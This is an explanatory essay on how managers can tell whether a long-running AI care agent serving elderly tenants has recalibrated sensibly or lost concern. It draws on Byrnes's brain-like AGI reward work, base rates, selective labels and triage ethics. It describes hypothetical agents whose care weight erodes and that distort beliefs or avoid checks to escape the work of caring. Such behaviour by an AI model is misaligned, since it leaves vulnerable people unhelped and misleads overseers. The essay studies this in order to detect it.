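# Telling justified recalibration from lost concern in long-running AI agents

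## What does it mean for an agent to care less?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Some agents run for months, remember what happened and adjust to it, and some of these work with people who are ill, frightened, lonely or in danger. Such an agent may come to respond less to signs of distress than it did at the start. Nurses and emergency call handlers can change in the same way, and their colleagues usually want to know whether the person has learned which alarms matter or has stopped minding. The same question arises about agents, and it is hard to answer because the two changes can look identical from outside.

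Suppose a housing association uses an agent to look after two hundred older tenants who live alone. Each tenant has a pendant alarm and a microphone in the flat. When an alarm comes in, the agent can talk to the tenant, ring a relative, send one of the two wardens on duty, or do nothing. In its first month, the agent acted on 90% of alarms. A year later, with the same tenants and equipment, it acts on 60%. The manager does not know whether the drop is an improvement.

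There are innocent explanations for the figure of sixty. The agent has worked out that one man presses his pendant whenever he rolls over in his sleep, a woman on the second floor has asked it to stop ringing her daughter, and two wardens cannot be in three places at once. But the agent may also care less about the tenants than it used to, which could produce the same figure.

*Responsiveness* is how often and how strongly an agent acts on signs of distress. The *care weight* is how much another's welfare counts in the agent's choices, given what the agent believes and what it would give up by helping. An observer can see responsiveness but can't see the care weight directly.

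### A rule for helping

A simple rule connects the two. The agent helps when

w × p × b > c

where w is the care weight, p the probability that the distress is real, b the benefit of helping if it is, and c the cost of helping. Benefit and cost share a unit (call it points), and w is a pure number. At w = 1 a point of benefit to a tenant counts as much as a point of anything else the agent is after. At w = 0 it counts for nothing. Dividing through gives the rule in another form: the agent helps when p exceeds c / (w × b), so a lower care weight amounts to a demand for stronger evidence before acting.

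Any of the four quantities can turn help into silence. The figures in this table are made up, but the arithmetic is general.

| What changed over the year | w | p | b | c | w × p × b | Does the agent help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first month) | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| This alarm proved less reliable | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Help does less good | 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 8 | No |
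| Help costs more | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The tenant counts for less | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 8 | No |

A visit might do less good because a neighbour now looks in every evening, or be harder to staff because the association has let one warden go. A tenant's wish to be left alone also makes a visit less worthwhile, because an unwanted visit does less good and the intrusion does some harm. In the last row, nothing about the tenant or the building has changed, but the manager's log is the same as in the three rows above.

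The care weight w describes how an agent chooses, and a real agent need not contain any such number. An economist can likewise describe a shopper's tastes without supposing that the shopper consults a formula. The weight has meaning only relative to the other quantities in a choice. Cutting w from 1 to 0.4 has the same effect on this choice as multiplying the cost by 2.5. If the only drawback of sending a warden to one tenant is that another goes without, w appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. An agent whose concern for all its tenants had halved would therefore still send the warden to whoever needed one most. Its loss of concern would show only where tenants compete with something else, such as the association's money or the agent's other tasks.

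A high response rate also doesn't establish that the care weight was ever high. If sending a warden earns the agent praise, helping may benefit the agent overall, and then an agent with w = 0 helps every time. That could explain the agent's responses to the ninety alarms in the first month. So the manager has to ask what drove the early responses as well as what ended them.

We can use the rule to define three kinds of decline exactly. *Recalibration* is a fall in responsiveness that comes from better estimates of need, from competing needs or from respect for a person's wishes, while the care weight stays the same. *Erosion* is a fall that comes from a lower care weight, or from beliefs that the agent has distorted to avoid the discomfort or burden of caring. *Honest miscalibration* is a wrong estimate of need that the agent reached without any loss of concern.

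The second half of the definition of erosion counts a bent belief as lost concern, even though a bent belief is a change in p and the care weight might, strictly speaking, be intact. Two agents, for example, might both come to treat a tenant's crying as noise from a television. The first has a worn microphone that muffles voices. The second found listening closely unpleasant or demanding, and deciding that the sound was a television let it stop. Both estimates are wrong by the same amount, and the tenant is equally alone in both cases. A new microphone would fix the first agent, but the second would probably find some other reason not to listen. The second agent's belief is partly a product of what it would rather not have to do, so it seems right to count it as a failure of concern.

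A real decline in how often an agent acts will often have several causes. Suppose the agent no longer acts on thirty of every hundred alarms. Twenty of those might reflect good learning, six a faulty sensor and four a loss of concern. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the decline each cause explains. Even the four alarms ignored through loss of concern may matter a great deal if they come from tenants who are lying on the floor.

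### An agent that goes on learning

An agent's concern can erode only if something can change what the agent values. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has described a kind of agent whose values can change. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an artificial general intelligence that could invent technologies and carry out complex projects using algorithmic techniques similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one. Byrnes expects it to be a variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system comes to favour whatever has tended to precede a reward signal. A model-based system predicts the results of its actions with a learned model of the world. In an actor-critic system, one part proposes plans and another, the critic, scores them.

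In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, and the division carries over to the machine. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out producing more or less random output and learns everything it knows from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by the genome and does not learn in this way. One of its jobs is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, squirrels and people may have roughly similar learning algorithms but want different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards social standing. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a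 researcher who has proposed that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls the two-part picture a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature.

The steering subsystem does not represent abstract ideas such as debt or popularity. In a brain-like support agent, it would not represent tenancies or pendant alarms either. Any concern the agent had for its tenants would be in the learning subsystem, shaped by rewards from the simpler steering subsystem. Programmers would write the steering subsystem, or at least its most important part, as a reward function. According to Byrnes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), the wrong code for this function would produce an agent callously indifferent to human welfare, and no one yet knows what the right code is.

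The support agent's year also matters because a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran, and its wants would keep changing too. Developers train most familiar AI models before releasing them, and after release, rewards no longer alter the model's weights. Byrnes remarks in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a person who tries something that once appealed and finds it entirely miserable may try it once more, but probably not ten times more. The agent in its first month and the agent in its twelfth are two stages of one long training run, and nobody can infer the second from the first.

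### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes suggests that a signal he calls *Sympathy Reward* might make such an agent care about others. In people, it feels good when a friend, or someone they look up to, seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. The signal responds to what people believe as well as what they see, so news that a friend in another country is ill can hurt. A related signal, *Approval Reward*, operates when the other person is thinking about them, and makes people want their friends to like and credit them. Approval Reward could produce a good deal of helping on its own, and it is one way the support agent might have answered ninety alarms with little concern for the people who raised them.

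*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out Byrnes's hypothesis about the underlying circuit. Innate detectors for cues such as faces and voices switch on a flag that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". While the flag is on, attention shifts for a fraction of a second away from the body's own sensations, so any feeling then active in the cortex is probably one attributed to the other person. The steering subsystem turns that feeling into pleasure or displeasure, depending on a second setting that runs from friend to enemy, so a friend's pain is unpleasant but an enemy's may be welcome. A brief burst of bodily arousal then scales the reaction by how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. For example, Byrnes may feel equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss but still react more strongly to his boss's moods.

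It is an open question how much of this is right. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors that extend them, but he describes the specific social circuits as newer, more speculative, and at best oversimplified. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. On his view, feeling others' emotions as one's own is a natural consequence of how mammals learn about reward, so empathy arises by default and evolution merely builds on it. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*. His general reason is that a learner may at first respond to another's pain because it resembles its own, but will in time learn to tell them apart, because only its own pain comes with a penalty. If he is right, we should expect concern that rests on resemblance alone to fade over a year of experience. I take this to be an argument about how learning algorithms generalise,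 and it would be good to test it on an agent.

The arousal multiplier closely resembles the care weight, and the comparison is useful, but the multiplier scales a reward while the care weight describes choices. Rewards influence choices through what Byrnes calls a *desire*, a learned concept that has come to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward arrived. When the support agent weighs a plan to send a warden, its choice depends on the learned desire that the tenant be all right. The reward, if there is one, comes later and adjusts the desire for next time.

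An agent's learned values can conflict with its reward function. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, even though taking it would bring plenty of reward. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blunts the reward itself. A desire can thus conflict with the reward function and still persist for a while. In Byrnes's account, though, it lasts only if it captures a real and persistent pattern in the rewards, and the agent unlearns it when it stops predicting them. An agent's concern can therefore fade even if no engineer changes the reward code.

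Sympathy Reward can make another's suffering unpleasant to witness, and one can end that unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), a later post in Byrnes's series, mentions that people can shut the sufferer out in compassion fatigue, the exhaustion and reduced concern that people report after long exposure to others' pain. Bent beliefs count as erosion because the motive for bending them can come from the same signal that was supposed to produce the caring.

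Strengthening the signal does not solve the problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an arbitrarily strong Sympathy Reward would produce an agent that ruthlessly tries to make everyone feel blissful, regardless of what they want, while an arbitrarily weak one would do nothing. There should be a workable range in between, but he does not know where it lies, and he lists protocols for testing his plan's assumptions as still missing.

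### Caring as something that lasts

Philosophers have mostly written about caring in people, but several of their accounts bear on what the manager should look for. In *The Importance of What We Care About*, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that caring, unlike a desire, cannot last only a moment. Someone who cares about a thing is invested in it, stands to lose when it is harmed and to gain when it thrives, and guides their conduct accordingly over time. For Bennett Helm, in *Emotional Reason*, to care about something is to find it worthy of attention and action, which consists in a pattern of connected emotions. If I fear for a friend in surgery, I should be relieved when she comes through and grieved if she does not. Fear followed by indifference to the outcome would cast doubt on whether I cared. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Caring and Internality*, likewise treats caring as a structured combination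 of emotions, emotional dispositions and desires that unfolds reliably as circumstances change. She thinks young children can care, so caring does not require sophisticated reflection about one's own motives.

The care weight captures less than any of these accounts. Helm and Jaworska make emotion part of caring, and w doesn't settle whether an AI agent has emotions. But we can describe some of the pattern of caring, especially attention, without answering that question. Suppose two agents both put the chance of a real emergency at one in twenty, and a warden's visit has a benefit of 100 and a cost of 10, as before. Neither agent will send a warden on those odds. Suppose they can also make a phone call, at a cost of 2, to find out whether the emergency is real. With w = 1, discovering a genuine emergency is worth 100 − 10 = 90, so the call is worth 4.5 on average and the agent makes it. With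 w = 0.4, the discovery is worth 40 − 10 = 30, so the call is worth only 1.5 on average and the agent doesn't make it. The agent that cares more finds out more, roughly as Helm's account of attention would suggest.

In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Philip Pettit argues that a friend is someone who would favour you across a range of possible situations, including some that never arise and some where favouring you would be a nuisance. A person who helps only because it is convenient today gives you the same help as a friend would without giving you friendship.

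If caring works this way, a record of what an agent did is limited evidence of how much it cares, because the record covers only the circumstances that occurred. Byrnes makes a related observation about ordinary life. When Bob is suffering and Alice does not know it, or is abroad and can do nothing, her failure to help is almost no evidence about whether she cares. In the terms of the rule, p was too low or c too high for w to make a difference. Learning about w requires a *counterfactual probe*, a test that changes one condition, such as certainty or cost, to see whether the agent's response changes as it would if its concern were unchanged.

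Whether a test can distinguish recalibration from lost concern depends on which condition it changes and by how much. Suppose one agent has recalibrated, so that w is still 1 but p has fallen to 0.05, and another has eroded, so that p is still 0.2 but w has fallen to 0.4. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 10, the products are 5 and 8, and both agents ignore the alarm. If the manager then makes the distress certain by having a warden in the flat report that the tenant has fallen, the products rise to 100 and 40, and both agents help. A manager who stopped there would miss the second agent's loss of concern. The agents act differently only if the cost of helping also rises enough. At a cost of 50, for example, the first agent still sends someone and the second leaves the tenant where she is.

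## When should an agent discount signs of distress?

In that comparison, the recalibrated agent had cut its estimated probability of a real emergency from 0.2 to 0.05, and the cut was right by assumption. In practice, an agent needs grounds for doubting an alarm. The best grounds are the outcomes of earlier alarms, but a lot can go wrong when an agent uses those outcomes to decide to stay silent.

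### What a lower base rate justifies

Of a thousand disturbances in the tenants' flats, such as a thud in the night or a raised voice, some are real crises. The *base rate* is the share that are real crises, before the agent considers whether the tenant has pressed the pendant. Suppose that tenants press it in 90% of real crises and 30% of other cases. The agent first put the base rate at 20%, but over the year it has learned that the rate is 4%.

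| In 1,000 disturbances | Base rate 20% | Base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Real crises | 200 | 40 |
| Real crises with an alarm | 180 | 36 |
| Other cases with an alarm | 240 | 288 |
| All alarms | 420 | 324 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 43% | 11% |

Tenants use the pendant the same way in both columns, but an alarm is less likely to mean a crisis where crises are rarer. An alarm is three times as likely in a crisis as otherwise, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of a crisis by three. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4 (a 43% chance), and odds of 1 to 24 become 1 to 8 (an 11% chance).

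Suppose a visit gains 10 points if the crisis is real and loses 2 points whether or not it is, with a care weight of 1. The agent should then help whenever p, the probability that the crisis is real, exceeds 0.2. It was therefore right to visit when it estimated p at 43%, and is right to stay silent now that its estimate is 11%. The right choice changes at a base rate of one in thirteen, or about 7.7%. The agent's change in behavior is recalibration because its care weight has stayed the same.

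When the agent ignores pendant alarms, 36 tenants in real trouble still go without help in every thousand disturbances. The agent forgoes 360 points of benefit to them because it would lose 648 points by answering all 324 alarms. It should also discount an alarm only as far as the evidence supports. Suppose it hears a cry as well as the alarm, and the cry is independently three times as likely in a crisis as in a false alarm. The odds of a crisis rise from 1:8 to 3:8, a probability of 27%, and the agent should send someone.

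### When a miss costs far more than a visit

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10 points. A tenant with a broken hip who lies on the floor until morning may lose far more than that. Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of bodily defences such as pain, cough and panic, calls the relevant idea the smoke detector principle. People put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a detector that missed a fire would be much worse. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) states the rule formally: an animal should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds the harm from responding divided by the harm from failing to respond. This is the rule for helping with w = 1. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack is as bad as losing 10,000, the animal should run from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of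 such responses will be false alarms, but still normal. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, since more suspicious noises will be lions more often.

If we raise the benefit of a visit from 10 to 100 points and leave the cost at 2, the agent's threshold falls to 2%. An alarm with an 11% chance of being real is well above that, and the base rate would have to drop below about 0.7% before ignoring alarms made sense. So an agent that has correctly learned that crises are rare may still be wrong to stop responding. It may well also know the stakes less accurately than the base rate, because it sees hundreds of alarms a year and perhaps only two or three disasters.

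In seismology, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* similarly argues that a public warning system is useful for a given purpose only if a missed alert does more harm than a false one. Even users with little patience for false alerts should therefore set the alert threshold well below the level of shaking that does damage. If they set it at the damage level, the most common outcome is a missed alert.

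So a manager can't conclude from a long list of wasted visits that the agent is too sensitive. Nesse uses a medical example to warn about suppressing a defence because it is usually triggered unnecessarily. Doctors can often suppress a cough safely, but suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Giving the agent better information is safer than making it less sensitive, because it can then raise fewer false alarms without missing more crises.

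### Silence that confirms itself

The calculation so far assumes that the agent finds out which alarms were real, which it mostly does by sending someone to check. If it overestimates how often alarms are real, it keeps sending people, learns that the tenants are safe, and corrects its estimate. But an agent whose estimate is too low stops sending people and may never discover the mistake.

A learner that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove stays away from it and so never learns that it has cooled.

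Bad luck is enough to cause this. Suppose the base rate really is 20%, so that 43% of alarms are real, and the agent judges each of its 200 tenants separately, ignoring any tenant whose first ten alarms include at most one real crisis. Chance will produce such a run for about 3% of tenants, so the agent will stop answering roughly six people whose alarms are as trustworthy as everyone else's.

The bias can appear even if the agent only samples someone less often and never cuts them off completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option whose true average payoff is zero. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if those two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. With a standard deviation of 1, the learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. This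 happens because ten further samples dilute an early average of +1 to about one sixth, while a single further sample dilutes an early average of −1 only to minus two thirds. Denrell proves that the beliefs of ideal Bayesian learners are correct on average, but that most of these learners still underestimate an option if a good start leads them to sample it more. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but they accumulate slowly for a tenant whose alarms the agent rarely checks.

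Machine learning researchers call the general problem *selective labels*, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant can't learn whether that person would have turned up for trial. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further testing.

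A manager who audits the agent has the same blind spot. The core problem, according to D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), is that the data for judging a decision system come from the system one wants to improve. If the manager checks only the alarms that led to visits, the agent may look very accurate even if it dismissed real emergencies. Someone will eventually find a tenant who has died or broken a hip, but a tenant who lay on the floor for two hours and then got up unaided may leave no trace in the log.

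More training on the same records can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a system retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In a rough version of the proof using loans, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have one profile and one in ten another. A lender that accepts only the rarer profile sees every loan repaid, and each retraining strengthens its preference for that profile. The best model available, given every applicant's outcome, would have no preference. A support agent could make the same mistake if it visited only tenants who shout and concluded that shouting is the sign of real need.

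The obvious remedy is to keep checking some of the alarms that the agent would otherwise ignore. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an AI agent with a gate that decides which actions go ahead, and recommends guaranteeing every candidate action a minimum chance of going ahead. Randomizing only among candidates that pass the gate does not help, because those below its threshold still have no chance.

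An agent can make such checks at a fairly small loss. Suppose it believes the base rate is 4% and visits one in twenty of its 324 discounted alarms, chosen at random. The 16 or so visits use 32 points and, if the agent is right, bring back about 18, for a net loss of 14 points per thousand disturbances. If the agent is wrong and the base rate is still 20%, there will be 420 alarms, and about 21 checks will find about nine real crises where the agent expected two. Denrell and March warn that protections of this kind also keep a learner attached to options that really are poor. With these figures, though, the checks look well worth making.

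A warden could also learn outcomes by asking the next morning what had happened, whether or not anyone had visited at the time. An experiment on trust in *Why So Cynical?* suggests that this sort of feedback works. Participants watched short videos of strangers and said whether they would trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

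An agent in this trap may be honestly miscalibrated. But if it can tell that its estimate rests on six old visits, and it never makes the phone call that would test the estimate because the answer might create work, this begins to look like lost concern.

### What people do when nobody comes

The tenants are learning too. If one press of the pendant brings nobody, a tenant may press it five times, or say "I can't breathe" when they can breathe but are frightened. Another may stop pressing it. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that a system's predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict.

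Reports of pain provide some evidence of escalation. Boring, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, asked 338 people in the United States why they had ever overstated or understated their pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 77 who gave reasons for overstating it, 47 wanted to make sure they were treated, including 26 who specifically wanted the doctor to take them seriously or help them. One participant, a Black woman, wrote that she felt she had to overreact to be taken seriously. Boring and colleagues suggest that doctors' scepticism may lead patients to exaggerate more. The study supports this suggestion but does not prove it, because it relied on people's recall of their motives and did not vary how sceptical the doctors were.

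Other people withdraw. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that people who repeatedly fail to get a hearing lose confidence in their own testimony and may in time stop speaking. *Medical misogyny*, a 2026 paper on women's healthcare in the UK, points out that when clinicians ignore a patient, her family and friends may lose trust as well. Similarly, a daughter who used to ring the support agent with worries about her mother might stop calling.

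These reactions change how often tenants press the pendant, which the agent assumes is in 90% of real crises and 30% of minor cases. With the base rate still at 4%, if neglected tenants begin to press it in 60% of minor cases, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 11% to 6%. If they instead lose heart and press it in only 45% of real crises, the chance also falls to 6%, and more than half of all crises now pass without an alarm. In both cases the evidence will support the agent's scepticism, though its own silence helped make the alarms less informative.

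Tenants might instead start saving the pendant for emergencies. If they press it in 10% of minor cases and still in 90% of crises, 27% of alarms will be real. The agent should then start answering again, but it will notice the change only if it has kept checking.

### How much do people exaggerate?

An agent may learn to discount reports for exaggeration, as well as learning a base rate. For instance, it might treat a reported pain of 8 as a 6. Whether the discount is right depends on where the agent learned it.

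*Over-Rating Pain is Overrated* (Boring, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that most people say they report their pain as it is, yet believe that others usually overstate theirs, a pattern it calls the *fundamental pain bias*. *Psychologists uncover evidence of a fundamental pain bias* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports that the research involved 92 students and then 248 adults, and that overstatement was more likely when participants imagined themselves in surgical settings. An agent that learned a single exaggeration rate on a surgical ward could therefore misjudge the pain of people who call from home.

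The finding doesn't show who is mistaken. Most people may be honest about their own pain and wrong about everyone else, or they may flatter themselves. Nobody can compare a reported 7 with the pain itself. The 2021 answers offer a hint, although they probably come from largely the same participants and so aren't independent support. About as many people gave reasons for having understated their own pain (79) as for having overstated it (77), and 122 volunteered that they did neither. When the same participants explained other people's reports, 196 gave reasons for overstatement and 131 for understatement. People may therefore see more exaggeration in others than there is.

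Clinicians tend to think that patients are in less pain than they report. An agent that learns from clinical notes or from human ratings of distress may therefore pick up observers' beliefs about exaggeration and treat them as facts about patients. The risk is smaller when a tenant may have fallen, because a warden can see whether the tenant is on the floor. With pain and fear, someone else's opinion is often the only check on the discount.

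A discount that is accurate on average can still be unfair to people who report their distress candidly. If some patients know that a nurse will subtract two points from their pain scores, they may report a 6 as an 8, and the subtraction then gives the right score. But a patient who reports a 6 as a 6 gets treatment for a 4.

### Discounting a person because of their group

Suppose a woman with a diagnosed anxiety disorder moves into one of the flats. The agent's records show that tenants with this diagnosis press the pendant more often than others when they are not in danger, but it has no record of her. Should the agent give her first alarm less weight?

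The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where a hearer gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice about their social group. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* repeats one of her examples, in which a white police officer's racial prejudice leads him to disbelieve a Black driver who truthfully says the car is his. The officer wrongs the driver as someone who knows something and is trying to tell it. Kidd and Carel extend the idea to illness, where stereotypes such as "the moaner" and "the drama queen" lead professionals to disregard what ill people tell them.

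Neither account requires an agent to believe everyone. Kidd and Carel grant that some illnesses make people less reliable, and a hearer may reasonably doubt a known liar. The agent also does no injustice to the man who sets off his pendant in his sleep when it learns from his record. Discounting becomes unjust when it comes from a stereotype. In two studies reported in *Gender Biases in Estimation of Others’ Pain*, observers underestimated women's pain relative to men's, and their stereotypes about gender and pain predicted the bias. The observers also prescribed more psychotherapy for the women and more pain medicine for the men. An agent trained on such judgements could reproduce the injustice without any hostility.

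The new tenant's case is harder because the statistic about her group may be true. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu discusses a social club with 500 guests, five of whom are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. The chance that a Black man in the lobby is a member of staff is 91%. Basu holds that believing he is staff is unjustified, even though a 90% chance of rain would be enough for most people to believe that it will rain. Her reason is that the belief about the man risks wronging him, and a belief needs more evidence as that risk increases. This position, called *moral encroachment*, is controversial because on the traditional view only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified.

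Bolinger reaches a related conclusion in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, without assuming that a belief by itself can wrong anyone. To *accept* a claim, in this argument, is to take it for granted, treating the question as closed and paying less attention to contrary evidence. Bolinger argues that accepting a claim about a person on the strength of a group statistic exposes that person to harm if the claim is mistaken. When many others rely on the same statistic, the mistakes repeatedly harm the same people. In the worked example, the agent leaves 36 real alarms unanswered in every thousand disturbances. Spread across 200 tenants, that is fewer than one for every five people. If all 36 come from twenty tenants with the same diagnosis, each of those tenants has nearly two unanswered alarms on average.

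But ignoring base rates also hurts people. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, begins with a manual for intelligence analysts that warns against errors in estimating probabilities, and treats the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment as real. In a care setting, inaccuracy harms third parties. A hundred visits to alarms that are 11% likely to be real reach about 11 people in crisis, while a hundred visits to alarms that are 43% likely to be real reach about 43, and the additional 32 people have moral claims too. Moral stakes can even count in favour of using a generalisation. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes racial generalisations for which high stakes make the resulting beliefs easier to justify. Something similar could happen in care if a statistic led an agent to check sooner on tenants at special risk.

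The reply depends on the base rate being accurate, however. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* argues that unjust social structures shape the regularities people come across. Selective labels are one way this can happen. If wardens have long been slow to visit anxious tenants, they will have confirmed fewer of those tenants' crises, and the records will make the group look less reliable than it is.

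Bolinger distinguishes accepting a claim from merely finding it probable. The agent can therefore reasonably estimate an 11% chance that the new tenant is in a real crisis without taking it for granted that she is safe. It can ring her, keep listening, and replace her group's record with her own as quickly as possible. Suppose it counts the group's rate as nine earlier alarms, one of them real. The agent can learn how many of her first three alarms are real only if somebody checks them. If two are, the estimate rises to 3 in 12, or 25%, and the agent should start sending someone routinely.

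When checking takes little effort, concern for the tenant and concern for accuracy lead to much the same action. They diverge when there isn't enough help to go round. Bolinger allows a person to act on a generalisation if refusing to do so would risk a harm of similar weight, and leaving someone else on the floor is such a harm. The new tenant has a serious complaint if nobody even rings her, but a weaker one if the only free warden goes first to a neighbour whose alarm is four times as likely to be real.

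## When do scarce resources or respect for choice justify holding back?

An agent that sends its only free warden to the more likely emergency is practising *triage*, deciding who gets help first when there isn't enough for everyone. It may believe everything a tenant tells it, care about her as much as ever, and still send nobody to her. It may also hold back because she has asked it to. Both count as recalibration if the shortage or the request is the real reason.

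### Two hours and three tenants

Suppose one warden has two hours left on a night shift when three tenants call. Ines is stuck in the bath, Frank is having a panic attack and wants someone with him, and Rosa has run out of heart tablets. None of them needs an ambulance. Helping Ines takes an hour and brings 60 points of benefit, after allowing for the chance that the agent has misjudged her situation. Helping Frank also takes an hour and brings 30 points. Helping Rosa takes both hours, because the only open pharmacy is far away, and brings 80 points. Each hour costs the housing association 5 points in wages.

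On a quiet night, fetching the tablets would cost 10 points, and an agent with a care weight of 1 would send the warden at once. Tonight, fetching them would also leave Ines and Frank without help. They would have gained 90 points for the same 10 in wages, a net gain of 80. That forgone gain is an *opportunity cost*, and it raises the full cost of helping Rosa from 10 points to 90, which is more than the 80 she would gain. The agent should leave her waiting, although she needs help more than either of the others and the agent's care weight has not changed.

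| Warden hours available | Best plan | Benefit | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines | 60 | Frank and Rosa |
| 2 | Ines and Frank | 90 | Rosa |
| 3 | Ines and Rosa | 140 | Frank |
| 4 | Everyone | 170 | Nobody |

With a third hour, the plan adds Rosa and drops Frank, so the agent has to replan whenever capacity changes rather than just work down the old list.

An agent that cared much less would often make the same choice, since the tenants are competing mainly with each other. At w = 0.4 it would still help both Ines and Frank, but at w = 0.15 it would help only Ines and leave the warden idle for an hour, because Frank's 30 points would count for only 4.5, less than the hour's wages. A manager who suspects lost concern should therefore look for unused hours before arguing about who should have come first.

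### Which grounds for refusal do hospitals accept?

Hospitals needed rules for such choices when COVID-19 threatened to overwhelm their intensive care units. The Nebraska Medical Emergency Operations Center's *Health Care Crisis Protocol for the State of Nebraska* (2021) ranks patients mainly by their chance of survival, giving priority to those with the fewest points. Each adult gets 1 to 4 points for how badly their organs are failing, as measured by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and 4 more if they would probably die within a year even after surviving the present illness. A patient with a SOFA score of 8 gets 2 points and is in the highest-priority group, but also having a condition likely to be fatal within the year would raise the total to 6 and move the patient to the lowest-priority group.

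Triage officers may not consider race, disability, ability to pay, homelessness, perceived social worth or how much care someone has used in the past. By that standard, the agent can't use Frank's four visits this week as a reason to pass him over, unless those visits show that a fifth would do him less good. The protocol also forbids refusing people because a disability would make their treatment longer or use more staff time. If Rosa's visit took two hours because she was deaf and the warden needed an interpreter, the agent could not count the second hour against her.

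Guidelines differ on whether to consider how long a patient is expected to need a resource. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Annex*, a template from a US federal information service that does not represent official policy, includes expected duration of use among the considerations when a hospital decides whether to stop life support. It also warns against using SOFA as a primary basis for individual decisions, because the score predicts survival poorly and can fail to distinguish long-standing kidney disease from a new injury. Nebraska tries to correct for the kidney problem by capping the points that kidney disease can add.

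There is little evidence for any scoring system. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026) reports that a 21-member panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against a formal triage tool. A housing association's home-made score is unlikely to have better support. Following a score can show that the agent treated tenants consistently, but the score may still rank them badly.

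Rules also differ on whether to take help away from one person to give it to another. Nebraska's triage teams can reallocate treatment from a patient who is unlikely to survive. A 2022 German law prohibited this, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains. The law allowed doctors to consider only the patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and normally required two of them to agree after independent examinations. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in November 2025 without ruling on its substance, because the federal government had no power to legislate on the matter. An agent could therefore reasonably follow either policy when deciding whether to call a warden away from Frank halfway through his panic attack.

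### Saving the most or giving everyone a chance

Rosa might object that no one person stands to lose 90 points. Ines stands to lose 60 and Frank 30, and neither suffers the other's loss, while Rosa stands to lose 80. She might question why two smaller claims should add up to outweigh her larger one, and ask the agent to toss a coin between her and the pair. This would save 85 points on average, 5 fewer than always helping the pair, and would give everyone an equal chance of being helped.

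Ines and Frank can reply that each of them counts too. If the agent would toss a coin between Ines and Rosa, and would still toss it when Frank also needs help, his need has made no difference to the decision. The coin also leaves two people without help half the time.

The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee Final Report* (2023) describes how the committee met for more than a year to try to settle a version of this dispute, but did not reach a consensus. Members most often favoured giving priority to patients likely to survive their hospital stay, but they agreed that every approach rests on value judgements, even those that use seemingly objective medical data. The state had already abandoned its 2018 guidelines after critics pointed out that they would have given less access to treatment to communities that injustice had left with more chronic disease.

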